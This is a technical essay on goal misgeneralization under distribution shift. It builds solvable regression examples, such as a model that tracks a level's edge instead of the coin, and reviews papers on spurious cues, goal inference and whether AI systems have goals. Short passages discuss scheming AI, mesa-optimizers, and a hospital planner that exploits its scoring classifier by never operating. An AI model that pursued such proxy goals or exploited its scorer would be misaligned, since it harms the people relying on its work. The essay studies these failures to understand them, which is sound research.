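D'Amour and colleagues give a genetic example in which nobody designed the shift to cause harm. Researchers often predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. People tend to inherit variants in clusters, so a model usually includes one variant from each cluster, which may not be the one that affects the trait. Many of the model's features are therefore proxies. The team used data from a mostly British population to build 1,000 such models of pressure inside the eye, choosing different variants to represent the clusters.

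All 1,000 predicted about equally well for other British people, but their accuracy varied far more in a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.20). A standard method of choosing representatives did slightly better than random choice in the British group and no better in the non-British group.

This does not contradict the linear trends that Miller and colleagues found. Their models ranged from poor to excellent, whereas these 1,000 were nearly equal to begin with, and rank correlations are usually lower when the range is narrow. Still, an engineer choosing between good candidates usually faces a similarly narrow range. The example also may not be a pure covariate shift. If a variant and its neighbours are inherited together less often in the second group, the relation between the chosen variants and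 eye pressure changes too.

### Inputs that depend on the agent's actions

The regression formulas take the test inputs as given, but an agent's return is a sum of rewards over the situations that its own actions lead to. In the corner maze, the game ends when the mouse collects the cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse is never in the corner while the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese is elsewhere at test time, an agent that heads for the corner reaches this unfamiliar situation and may stay there until time runs out. An agent that heads for the cheese may never encounter it, so the two agents have different test inputs even in the same maze.

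Treating the whole level as the input removes this dependence, since the agent does not choose its levels. The output is then a whole sequence of actions, and the average error per action is a poor predictor of the sequence's outcome. Suppose that the correct route to a coin takes 100 steps, and that two agents each choose the wrong action at one of these steps on average. The first has a 1% chance of error at each step, independently of the others, and any mistake is fatal, so it reaches the coin in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of levels. The second errs only where the route to the coin splits from the route to the end of the level. It always takes the wrong turn there, so it reaches the end every time and never reaches the coin. Both agents have the same average error along the correct route, but the first fails because it lacks capability, while the second seems to have the wrong goal.

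### How the theorists could reply

The general method doesn't need most of these assumptions, which belong to particular theorems. With the formula of Canatar and colleagues, a researcher can choose a target that depends only on the coin, a training distribution in which the coin is at the end of the level, and a test distribution in which it is elsewhere. The formula also applies when the training inputs have zero variance in some directions. In their linear example, the part of the error that no amount of data removes is the test variance times the sum of the squared target weights in those directions.

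The target doesn't have to be random either. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite exact analyses of linear regression with non-random structure in the target, though without a shift. They also acknowledge that the effect of a shift often depends on the model. For example, moving a written character sideways usually harms a fully connected network but barely affects a convolutional one, which applies the same filters across the whole image. Exact theory can also handle a shift aimed at a particular model, as the calculation by D'Amour and colleagues does.

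Inputs that depend on the agent's actions are harder to include. Canatar and colleagues average over training sets while keeping the test distribution fixed. If the learned function determined the test distribution, each training set would have its own overlap matrix, and the average would no longer split into the terms of their formula. None of the three regression papers tries to include such inputs. A regression model could still show part of the pattern, because a proxy can mislead even a model that takes no actions, as in the invented example of classifiers that read the tags on X-rays.

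The reply works only if the researcher specifies the proxy and the shift in advance. Canatar and colleagues note a related limitation, that using their formula to choose the best training data requires exact knowledge of the test distribution, which may not be known when the data are chosen. They mention that a model could instead be judged by its worst performance over a set of possible test distributions, but leave open whether their approach extends to this case. Training against worst-case regret follows the same strategy, and it protects an agent only against shifts within the set of levels that the adversary can reach.

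## A two-feature regression that learns the wrong target

A researcher who specifies the proxy and the shift in advance can use exact theory to calculate what happens, and two features are enough to show this. In the house-price model, the shift exposed a weight that was too small. Regression can also replace the right answer with a different one.

### The coin and the edge

In this invented example, each level of a video game is described by two features: the position of the coin, c, and the position of the level's right edge, r, both measured from their averages. In training, c has a standard deviation of 1, r has a standard deviation of 3, and their correlation is 0.99. The shift removes the correlation but keeps the standard deviations the same. Because the correct output is always c, this is a covariate shift in the strict sense.

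On average, ridge regression learns the weights

w = (S + kI)⁻¹ S b,

where S is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, b = (1, 0) holds the true weights and k is the effective ridge. Here S has the variances 1 and 9 on its diagonal and the covariance 2.97 elsewhere, so

weight on c = (k + 0.179)/D and weight on r = 2.97k/D, with D = (1 + k)(9 + k) − 8.821.

The table gives the squared errors. The last column gives the error of the same predictions against a different target, r/3, which is the edge position rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

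| Effective ridge k | Weight on c | Weight on r | In-distribution error | Error after the shift | Error after the shift, measured against r/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.263 | 1.099 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.024 | 1.435 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.012 | 1.147 | 0.118 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.002 | 0.206 | 0.922 |

These figures exclude the effect of variation between training sets, which is small when the ridge penalty is large. With a penalty of δ = 100, the four rows correspond to about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 training examples, and the variation would add less than 0.01 to any error.

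A model that always predicts zero scores 1 in each error column. At k = 1, the regression performs excellently in training but does worse than that model after the shift. About 98% of the variance of its output on the new data comes from r, and its predictions are 27 times closer to the edge than to the coin in squared error. Calling the edge the model's "target" is an interpretation, since the regression contains only two weights. But this interpretation can be tested, because it implies that the output will follow the edge when the two features separate, as it does in the first three rows.

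### How shrinkage turns into substitution

The formula does not inherently favour r. As in the house-price model, ridge regression shrinks the true weight on each eigenmode, and it shrinks the weak modes most, but here each eigenmode is a mixture of the two features. The strong mode, 0.31c + 0.95r, has an eigenvalue of 9.98 and tracks the positions of the coin and the edge together. The weak mode, 0.95c − 0.31r, has an eigenvalue of about 0.018 and measures how far the two are from their usual relation, so only this separating mode distinguishes the coin from the edge.

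The true rule, c, equals 0.31 times the strong mode plus 0.95 times the separating mode, and the r terms of the two modes cancel. At k = 1 the model has learned 91% of the strong mode but only 1.8% of the separating mode, so almost nothing cancels the strong mode's r term. The model therefore gives r a positive weight, although its true weight is zero.

If c and r were uncorrelated in training, the same penalty would give weights of 0.5 and 0, and the error would be 0.25 both before and after the shift. More generally, when the features are themselves the eigenmodes and stay uncorrelated, shrinkage can make a model's predictions too small, but it cannot make them worse on average than always predicting zero. An error above 1 therefore indicates that the model has substituted one feature for another, though substitution can also occur with a smaller error. In the bottom row, r still supplies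 18% of the output's variance.

The overlap matrix of Canatar and colleagues shows the danger in advance. Its diagonal entry for the separating mode is about 100, because the variance along that mode after the shift is 1.79, about a hundred times its training value. They note that with enough data the learned function should approach the target, as long as the kernel can express all of it. In the example, enough data brings k far enough below 0.018 for the model to learn the coin.

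With a correlation of exactly 1, this never happens, because the separating mode has no variance. As k approaches 0, the weights approach (0.1, 0.3), which give an error of 0 in distribution and 1.62 after the shift. Weights of (1, 0) would fit the training data equally well, but their sum of squares is 1, compared with 0.1 for the weights that ridge regression chooses. A small weight on r is enough because r varies so much.

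The outcome therefore depends on the features' units. If r had the same standard deviation as c, the weights would be (0.5, 0.5) and the shifted error would be 0.5. If r had a third of the standard deviation of c, the error would be 0.02. When the proxy is perfect in training, many pairs of weights fit the data equally well, and the ridge penalty favours the pair that relies more on the feature with more variance.

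*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for a family of Gaussian distributions. A hidden nuisance variable z equals the label y plus noise in training, and −y plus noise at test time. The model's only inputs are noisy versions of y − z and y + z. The best predictor for the training distribution does worse at test time than a predictor that ignores the inputs.

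Puli and colleagues' example differs from the coin-and-edge regression in two ways. It is a concept shift, because the relation between the label and the visible inputs changes, whereas the rule in the coin-and-edge regression stays fixed. Puli and colleagues also score predictions by the probability they assign to the truth, which penalizes overconfidence as well as inaccuracy. If the second number in each of their Gaussian distributions is a variance, their predictor's squared error is about 0.78, still better than the 1 for ignoring the inputs. The coin-and-edge regression has a higher squared error than always predicting zero.

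### The error after the shift rises before it falls

As k falls from 10 to 1, the in-distribution error falls by a factor of eleven, while the shifted error rises by about 30%. The shifted error peaks near k = 0.7 and falls below 1 only when k is less than about 0.07. With the penalty of 100, getting the shifted error below 1 takes about 1,500 training examples, although the in-distribution error is already 0.024 after 100 examples.

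The model first learns the strong mode, which is useful as long as the coin and the edge move together. This makes its output larger and more dependent on r. It learns the separating mode later and transfers weight from r to c. An engineer watching only the training curve would see steady improvement throughout.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyze this dependence on the ridge in general. Each of their inputs has a core part, which determines the label, and a spurious part, which is only correlated with the core part. To measure a model's reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part of each input with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores the spurious part.

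Their main theorem gives a formula for this covariance when the numbers of examples and dimensions are large and comparable. For the two features here, the formula is 2.97 times the weight on r, which gives 0.44, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.32 for the four rows of the table. Reliance disappears with no ridge penalty, because the regression then recovers the true weights apart from noise, and with a very large one, because the output shrinks to zero.

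They also show that reliance sets a lower bound on error. If the label has no noise and both label and output have mean 0 and variance 1, the error on data with independent core and spurious parts is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), where C is the covariance. When C is 0.8, the error is at least 0.8.

Removing the ridge penalty is not always practical, because with noisy labels some penalty lowers the error on the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for uncorrelated core features of equal variance and enough data per dimension, that at the penalty with the lowest in-distribution error, reliance on the spurious feature is positive and still increases with the penalty. Tuning the penalty to minimize that error therefore leaves some reliance in place.

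Setting the ridge to zero does not solve the problem in random-feature regression either. Bombari and Mondelli show that a model with many more random features than examples makes almost the same predictions as linear regression with a positive ridge, even if its own ridge is zero. This positive ridge comes from the nonlinear function that produces the features, as did the constant ω in the slope formula.

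In a simulation with 2,000 examples, tanh produced a hidden ridge of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious part, while a function closer to linear produced a ridge of about 0.005 and almost no reliance. Adding training examples reduces this part of the penalty, but adding random features does not remove it. Two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks also still relied substantially on the spurious part with almost no explicit penalty.

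Bombari and Mondelli used the photographs to test the role of variance. They treated the background as the spurious part and spread its variance more evenly across directions, which makes it harder to learn. With the penalty fixed, the model relied less on the background, but its in-distribution loss rose, because most boats have blue backgrounds and the background had been helping it predict. This agrees with the two-feature example, where the large variance of r makes it an easy substitute for c.

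### Classifiers that use a cue they do not need

A penalty clearly pushes a regression toward small weights, but it is less obvious why a classifier would use a misleading cue when another feature always gives the right class. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) study this in linear classifiers in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They chose an easy task on purpose, in which the reliable features separate the classes perfectly, and the cue takes only two values and is independent of those features within each class.

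The simplest version has one reliable feature, equal to the label, and a cue that usually agrees with it. The maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the widest possible gap, ignores the cue however often it agrees, as long as the training data include at least one example of each kind of disagreement. So correlation alone does not explain the failure.

Nagarajan and colleagues find one explanation in the shape of real data. In handwritten digits and photographs, a classifier needs larger weights to separate more examples. It can avoid this cost by using the cue for the majority of examples, where cue and label agree, and using the reliable features only to correct the minority. Let q be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority with reliable features, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the cue takes the values 1 and −1, its weight is at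 least

1 − 2√q

and at most 1/q − 1. For q = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example that was at the minimum margin of 1. The saving resembles the one in the coin-and-edge regression, where leaning on r cut the sum of squared weights to a tenth.

Their other explanation is that training takes a long time to correct an early reliance on the cue. In its first steps, gradient descent increases the weight on the cue in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which cue and label agree. At p = 0.99 this is 0.98, close to the value of 1 for a feature that is always right. Later steps correct the error very slowly because the gradients shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. The cue's influence relative to the reliable features declines only as 1/ln t, where t is training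 time, so increasing t from a thousand to a million halves it.

This problem is milder with squared error. In the coin-and-edge regression without a penalty, gradient descent would halve the unlearned part of the separating mode every 39 units of training time, which is still more than 500 times slower than for the strong mode.

To isolate the effect of slow training, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset in which an added cue agreed with the label in exactly half the images. They then copied the agreeing images until those images outnumbered the rest ten to one. Copying adds no new distinct data points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. But neural networks trained on the enlarged set were more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both with digits and with CIFAR-10 photographs.

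They prove that linear classifiers on these easy tasks do not rely on misleading cues when neither mechanism is present. They do not extend this guarantee to harder tasks or deep networks. They conclude that misleading cues cause failures through several mechanisms, so a single remedy may not be enough.

### A few examples that separate the features

The correlation of 0.99 would result if coin and edge were perfectly correlated in 99% of training levels and independent in the other 1%. Raising the share of independent levels raises the eigenvalue of the separating mode almost in proportion. In the next table, the effective ridge stays at 0.1.

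| Share of levels with independent coin and edge | Eigenvalue of separating mode | Weight on c | Weight on r | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 2% | 0.036 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.089 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.174 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Raising the share of separating levels from zero to 10% changes the regression from tracking the edge to tracking the coin fairly well. In CoinRun, randomizing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, but the regression gives no reason to expect 2% to be special. The result depends on how large the separating eigenvalue is compared with k. With k at 0.01, a share of only 1% lowers the shifted error to 0.206. This may help explain why some mazes needed about 10% of distinguishing levels and others only 1%, although nobody has measured an effective ridge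 for those agents.

Weighting can substitute for extra examples. If each separating level in the 1% case counted ten times, such levels would make up about 9% of the total weight, close to the bottom row of the table. Puli and colleagues also reweight the training data, making the nuisance independent of the label, and then search for a summary of the inputs that carries information about the label without mixing in the nuisance. They prove that a predictor built on such a summary never does worse than ignoring the inputs, whatever the relation between nuisance and label. In their Gaussian family, the sum of the two inputs works because z cancels.

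This remedy requires someone to identify the nuisance beforehand. It also requires every combination of nuisance and label to be possible in training. If the coin is always at the edge, there are no examples with the coin elsewhere to reweight.

### When more accurate models do worse

Over part of its range, the coin-and-edge regression has higher error after the shift when its error before the shift is lower. Sanyal and colleagues show a similar reversal in classifiers, but there it comes from memorizing wrong labels. In their theorem, a few signal features determine the label, and the shift moves only the other, irrelevant features. The proof requires three conditions: the classifier's weights on the irrelevant features are not too small, the shift tends to move those features against the weights, and the classifier's margins are modest.

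The probability of error on a previously correct example is then at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. Suppose their weights are all equal, the shift moves each feature by 0.5 on average in the harmful direction with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest margin is half what the theorem allows. The bound is then 27% with 10 irrelevant features and 96% with 100.

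Wrong labels produce the weights on irrelevant features that the theorem requires. The signal features cannot explain a randomly flipped label, so a classifier that fits every training example has to use irrelevant features to memorize it. In a simulation with one signal feature among 300, as the training set grew, it contained more wrong labels and the classifier used more irrelevant features. Accuracy rose on the training distribution and fell on the shifted one. Without label noise, more data improved accuracy on both distributions.

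Sanyal and colleagues found the same contrast in images. They trained over 400 networks on satellite photographs in which region was correlated with label. When the labels were noisy and the networks fit the training data perfectly, those that were more accurate before the shift were less accurate after it. The relation between the two accuracies was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive when training on noisy labels stopped short of a perfect fit. They conclude that a misleading correlation without noise was not enough to make the relation negative.

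The two-feature regression reverses without any noise. This does not contradict the clean-label network results, because those networks fitted their training data completely, whereas the regression reverses while the penalty still prevents a perfect fit. At a correlation of 0.99, a perfect noiseless fit would recover the coin.

Other experiments show reversals on real data without deliberately added noise. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the tissue images from Camelyon17. They froze all but the last layer of ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, then retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. Because the retrained layer is a linear classifier on fixed features, this is one of the closer experimental parallels to the solvable models.

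For nearly all ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The trend became much clearer when Teney and colleagues added classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another. Accuracy on the new hospital then rose with accuracy on the familiar ones up to a point and fell beyond it. They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, including one that involved sorting scientific abstracts into 172 subject categories, with test abstracts from a different period.

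Their explanation is that the best classifier for the old data is not the best for the new, so the two accuracies conflict even at the end of training. In the coin-and-edge example, the same weights are best for both distributions, and the conflict is temporary. It is hard to tell from the retraining runs which case applies, because a ten-pass run might stop before a slow recovery began.

Teney and colleagues also show how a study can miss the reversal. When they plotted all ten networks together, using only the classifiers retrained for ten passes, differences between the networks hid the downward trend within each. The plot instead showed a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on the new hospital.

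Averaging over test examples can also hide a reversal. Suppose that 90% of new levels keep the old relation between coin and edge, and the two are independent in the other 10%. As k decreases through its four values from 10 to 0.01, the overall error falls from 0.346 to 0.165, 0.125 and 0.022, and a plot of new error against old would slope upward like the usual line. But between the first two values of k, the error on the separating levels rises from 1.10 to 1.44.

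Salaudeen and colleagues looked for this kind of pattern when they searched benchmarks for subsets with a negative relation. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. Some of the selected subsets have recognizable content. In the wildlife photographs, the selected images tended to show partly hidden animals or come from infrared cameras, while the rest showed centred animals in daylight, as in training. In the X-rays, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged region around the heart. A less common lung-lining finding appeared in 68% of patients in the subset and 61% in the full set, so it describes the subset only loosely.

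A benchmark meant to detect substitution needs many examples in which the suspected cue and the right answer differ. In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, which are events such as a pandemic that change the relation between a cue and the label without a researcher arranging it.

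## Whether the asymmetry needs a separate goal component

The coin-and-edge regression has only two weights, but at an effective ridge of 1 it follows the edge closely and gets the coin badly wrong. Whether that counts as having the wrong goal depends on what a goal is. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so any learning system can have one. Other researchers look for something in the system, or in its task, that corresponds to the goal. Some philosophers hold that goals belong to an observer's description of a system and need not exist in the system itself.

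### A flight-booking assistant that learns only a goal

The flight-booking assistant of Shah and colleagues gives each flight the score

θ₁ × cost + θ₂ × stops + θ₃ × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and books the flight with the highest score. It learns the three weights by searching for values that reproduce past choices by its user, Alice. Her true weights are [−1, −5, −3], because she dislikes cost, stops and night flights. The assistant happens to learn [1, −5, 2], as if she liked expensive flights at night.

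The training data contain two of Alice's choices. Each time she took a non-stop night flight and rejected two flights with a stop.

| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: cost 7, non-stop, night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Choice 2: cost 8, non-stop, night (booked) | −11 | 10 |
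| Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the right flight in every example because stops alone determine the choice, and stops are the only feature on which the two sets agree. If every available flight were non-stop, Alice's weights would rank cheap day flights highest, while the learned weights would rank expensive night flights highest. In the test case of Shah and colleagues, the assistant books the worst available flight by Alice's standards.

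To define what the assistant is capable of, they assume that an engineer can retune it by resetting its three weights. Weights of [1, 0, 0] make it choose the most expensive flight, but no weights can make it choose by a feature it doesn't have. Since it can also be retuned to book as Alice would like, its failure meets their definition of goal misgeneralization.

This shows that the failure does not require a neural network. But unlike a regression, the assistant has a separate goal component. Its weight vector represents what it should achieve, and an engineer can change that vector without touching anything else. The rest of the assistant is a hard-coded rule to book the highest-scoring flight. Because the assistant did not learn this rule, no shift in the flights on offer could damage it. A model could show the asymmetry without a goal component only if it learned its skill and its aim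 together, in the same weights.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Ordinary image classifiers come closer, because nobody builds a goal component into them. Shah and colleagues suggest interpreting four published failures as goal misgeneralization. In these, classifiers meant to detect skin tumours, pneumonia, wolves and criminals responded to rulers, hospitals, snow and smiles. (They do not endorse the attempt to detect criminals from faces.)

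The wolf classifier is the clearest case. Its makers deliberately trained it on photographs in which every wolf had snow around it, and it then answered "wolf" whenever there was snow and "husky" otherwise. Shah and colleagues require the system in each of their main examples to score near the maximum on some non-trivial task, and detecting snow would qualify. They describe the pneumonia system only as more likely to predict the disease in images from hospitals with sicker patients, and the tumour system only as more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. A classifier could show either tendency by combining good evidence with bad, without detecting hospitals or rulers nearly perfectly.

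The capability is also hard to define. Shah and colleagues list it in all four cases as "image feature detection", which almost every classifier has, including most that fail. On that reading, nearly any reliance on a misleading cue would be a goal failure. Their criterion of quick tuning suggests a stricter test of whether the snow detector could become a wolf detector with a little further training, much less than a new network would need. If snow was enough to identify every wolf in training, the network may never have learned what a wolf looks like, in which case it lacks the capability. Shah and colleagues report no such test for these classifiers.

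Langosco and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers disagree about whether these exploit a bug in the classifier or features that predict the label in its training data. A bug would be a failure of skill, whereas using the features would be competent but misdirected. Langosco and colleagues call reliance on unreliable features a form of competent misgeneralization, so they agree with Shah and colleagues that some competence can survive in a classifier. But they doubt that anyone can separate that competence from what goes wrong.

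### Where reinforcement learning puts the division

In reinforcement learning, an agent's skills correspond to the environment's dynamics and its goals to the reward, which are separate parts of the task. A designer can move the coin in CoinRun without changing how jumping works. An observer can then check whether the agent still clears obstacles and, separately, where it goes. A supervised task has only one function from inputs to labels, and any mistake is a departure from it.

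However, a division in the task does not imply one in the agent. Langosco and colleagues trained feedforward networks with no planner and no module for scoring plans. One part of the network estimated future reward, but another part chose the actions. Nobody had built in a goal that an engineer could swap for another, though training may have produced one. Even so, in new environments the agents kept their skills while appearing to pursue the wrong goal.

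Hubinger and colleagues require more than this, since their mesa-optimizers search for plans that serve an explicit internal objective. Shah and colleagues treat the misgeneralization of such a system as one type of goal misgeneralization and do not assume that every case involves search. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann take an intermediate position. They say a policy has internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes, and the predictions and goals may be implicit in its weights. They add in a note that supervised networks could have such goals too, for instance language models trained to imitate people who have them. They considered a stricter requirement, closer to Hubinger and colleagues', but found it hard to say exactly what would satisfy it.

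Even an explicit objective may be a poor guide to what a system does. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planning system. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. For moderate N, the system's behaviour depends as much on the plans the language model tends to propose as on the classifier. For very large N, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

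For example, if one proposal in 10,000 is a plan of this sort, and such plans always get the lowest estimate, the system picks one 0.1% of the time when N is 10 and almost always when N is 100,000. The scoring component is identical in both cases, and an engineer who labelled it "avoid lawsuits" would have the wrong idea of the system's behaviour in either. The system with N at 100,000 can still fairly be described as competently pursuing a low score, so the example is a stronger argument against inferring a system's goal from a component's label than against inner objectives as such.

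### A policy does not determine its goal

If an agent has no labelled goal component, an observer cannot infer its goal from its behaviour without further assumptions, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves. The paper is about human preferences, but its mathematics applies to any agent.

A policy π describes an agent's behaviour by giving an action for every situation. A reward function R says how good each action is in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the agent's policy if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that, together with that reward function, fits the policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore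 the reward function and always return π.

An agent that always runs to the edge of the level, wherever the coin is, could therefore have any of these descriptions:

| Planner | Reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | Reaching the edge | Skilled, with the wrong goal |
| Takes the best route, but assumes that the coin is at the edge | Touching the coin | Right goal, false belief |
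| Does the opposite of what the reward favours | Staying away from the edge | Utterly incompetent |
| Runs to the edge whatever the reward is | Anything | No goal |

The top row describes a goal failure, and the row below it describes a capability failure. The agent behaves the same way in every row and every level, so watching it in more levels will not help tell the rows apart.

Simplicity does not single out the top row, although most people would choose that row because it seems simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, which sets a minimum length. A planner that ignores its reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, adds almost nothing to that minimum. Neither does a planner that maximizes immediate reward,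 paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. Reversing both the planner and the reward also leaves the length almost unchanged, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

They also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is longer than these degenerate ones. This depends on how much detail an account of human biases needs, and on measuring length in a sensible programming language. The conjecture seems less secure for a video-game agent, whose mistakes may be few and regular. The result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture.

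Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a goal requires "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. Researchers who diagnose goal misgeneralization also make such assumptions, for example that an agent which dodges every enemy isn't choosing its destination by mistake.

Engineers have evidence about an AI system beyond its policy, because they can retrain it. Suppose two agents behave identically in every level, but after ten training levels with moved coins, one seeks coins and the other still runs to the edge. The theorem doesn't cover this difference, since it concerns only an agent's policy before retraining. To interpret the difference, engineers still have to assume that fast relearning is a sign of existing skill, but this assumption is much weaker than a complete theory of the agent's planner.

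### Goals as descriptions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes his view as roughly that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well that description models it. Both formal definitions of goal misgeneralization draw on this idea.

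*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the idea. A mouse is goal-directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get the cheese. The measure is lowest when the mouse moves at random and highest when there is a single best route and the mouse always takes it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective, because it captures only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their objections is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and each goal can be split further. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Whether the mouse is pursuing the black hole then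 depends on how the analyst sets up the model.

CoinRun has the problem of detail as well. Langosco and colleagues point out that their agent might have been moving towards a tall, left-facing wall instead of moving right. Their further experiments favoured moving right. Experiments can narrow down the possible goals, although finer distinctions always remain. The analyst's choices don't make the result arbitrary, because anyone can recompute the fit once the candidate goals and the model are fixed.

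Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method, by Everitt and colleagues, that separates skill from goal without looking inside the system. The experimenters first measure an agent's abilities in controlled tests. They then work out the best the agent could do on the full task with those abilities, and compare that with what it does. If it does worse, it is not using abilities it has. For the CoinRun agent, one of the controlled tests might show whether it can reach a coin when nothing else in the level attracts it.

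Belrose and Pope take the descriptive view furthest. They argue against the idea that advanced AI systems will probably scheme, or pretend to share human aims while pursuing others. They say this idea rests on "goal realism", the view that a system's goal comes first and explains its behaviour. They defend "goal reductionism", the view that a system learns many habits triggered by different contexts, which people may or may not summarise as a goal. They also doubt that training will produce a "goal slot", a place in the system where one goal could replace another. A slot that could hold any goal would require the system to keep information irrelevant to its present task, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually perform better than networks assembled from reusable modules.

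Readers of the essay objected to several of these steps. One replied that evolution also shapes organisms as wholes, yet organisms are full of distinct parts. The same reader compared goal reductionism to behaviourism, which psychologists abandoned for good reasons. The essay's defence was that the case for behaviourism is stronger for AI, since training algorithms directly raise the probability of some actions and lower the probability of others. A reductionist could also identify goals with internal mechanisms rather than behaviour. Belrose and Pope anticipate this objection and answer that a change of goal would make no practical difference if it did not change behaviour in any possible scenario.

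That answer is reasonable if the possible scenarios include further training. The skilled agent with the wrong goal and the agent with a false belief behave identically in every level, but they might need quite different corrections.

The coin-and-edge regression supports part of the reductionist position. Its two weights determine what it outputs, and they contain no further fact about whether it "really" aims at the edge. Belrose and Pope make the same point about frogs that snap at both flies and small black dots. They reject the question of which the frog is really after, and say that training needs only to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". But the regression fails this requirement once the coin is no longer at the edge. Goal reductionism therefore removes the question of what a system really wants, but the system can still respond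 badly to a shift.

Belrose and Pope cite Miller and colleagues' work on thousands of image models as evidence that networks usually generalize well. This is a fair reply to the argument that networks should fail on new data because most functions that fit the training data do. It is weaker evidence about aims, as the X-ray tag example showed.

### Two outputs from one linear map

Adding a second output to the regression gives it something like a skill as well as an aim. In this invented example, the model has three inputs: the coin's position c, the edge's position r, and the height j of the next obstacle. The direction output should still equal c, and the jump output should equal j/3. Because j has a standard deviation of 3, both targets have a variance of 1. j is independent of c and r, both in training and after the shift. As before, the shift removes the correlation between c and r.

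With two outputs, ridge regression fits one weight matrix with a row per output. Neither the squared error nor the penalty mixes the rows, so each row is the same as if it were fitted separately. The errors of the two outputs add, as they do in the kernel formula of Canatar and colleagues. The jump output learns a fraction 9/(9 + k) of its target, and its error is (k/(9 + k))² on both distributions.

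| Effective ridge k | Jump error, before and after | Direction error before | Direction error after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.277 | 0.263 | 1.099 | 0.540 | 1.376 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 1.435 | 0.034 | 1.445 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 1.147 | 0.012 | 1.147 |
| 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.206 | 0.002 | 0.206 |

At k = 1, the jump error stays at 0.01 while the direction error grows sixtyfold. The direction output still follows the edge, so it is not random. Between k = 10 and k = 1, jumping improves on the new data while direction gets worse. A single linear map with no goal component can therefore keep one ability through a shift and consistently misdirect another.

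The total error hides this. If the jump error were 1.435 and the direction error 0.010, the total would be the same.

The asymmetry in this example, though, depends on which output we call the skill and which we call the goal. Suppose the output called "jump" depended on the two correlated features and the one called "direction" on the independent feature. The numbers would stay the same, but the model would now head for the right place and jump at the wrong height. In regression, whether an output transfers depends on the correlations among the features it needs, which gives no reason to expect skills to transfer better than goals.

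### From two outputs to an agent

Adding errors also ignores that the effect of a skill depends on the aim it serves. If jumping and direction are separate outputs, better jumping lowers the total error by the same amount whether the direction is right or wrong. But if an agent is heading to the wrong place, better jumping can make the outcome worse.

A linear rule can have this property if the agent applies it repeatedly. In another invented example, a runner starts at position 0 and at each step moves by

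a × (coin − position) + b × (edge − position).

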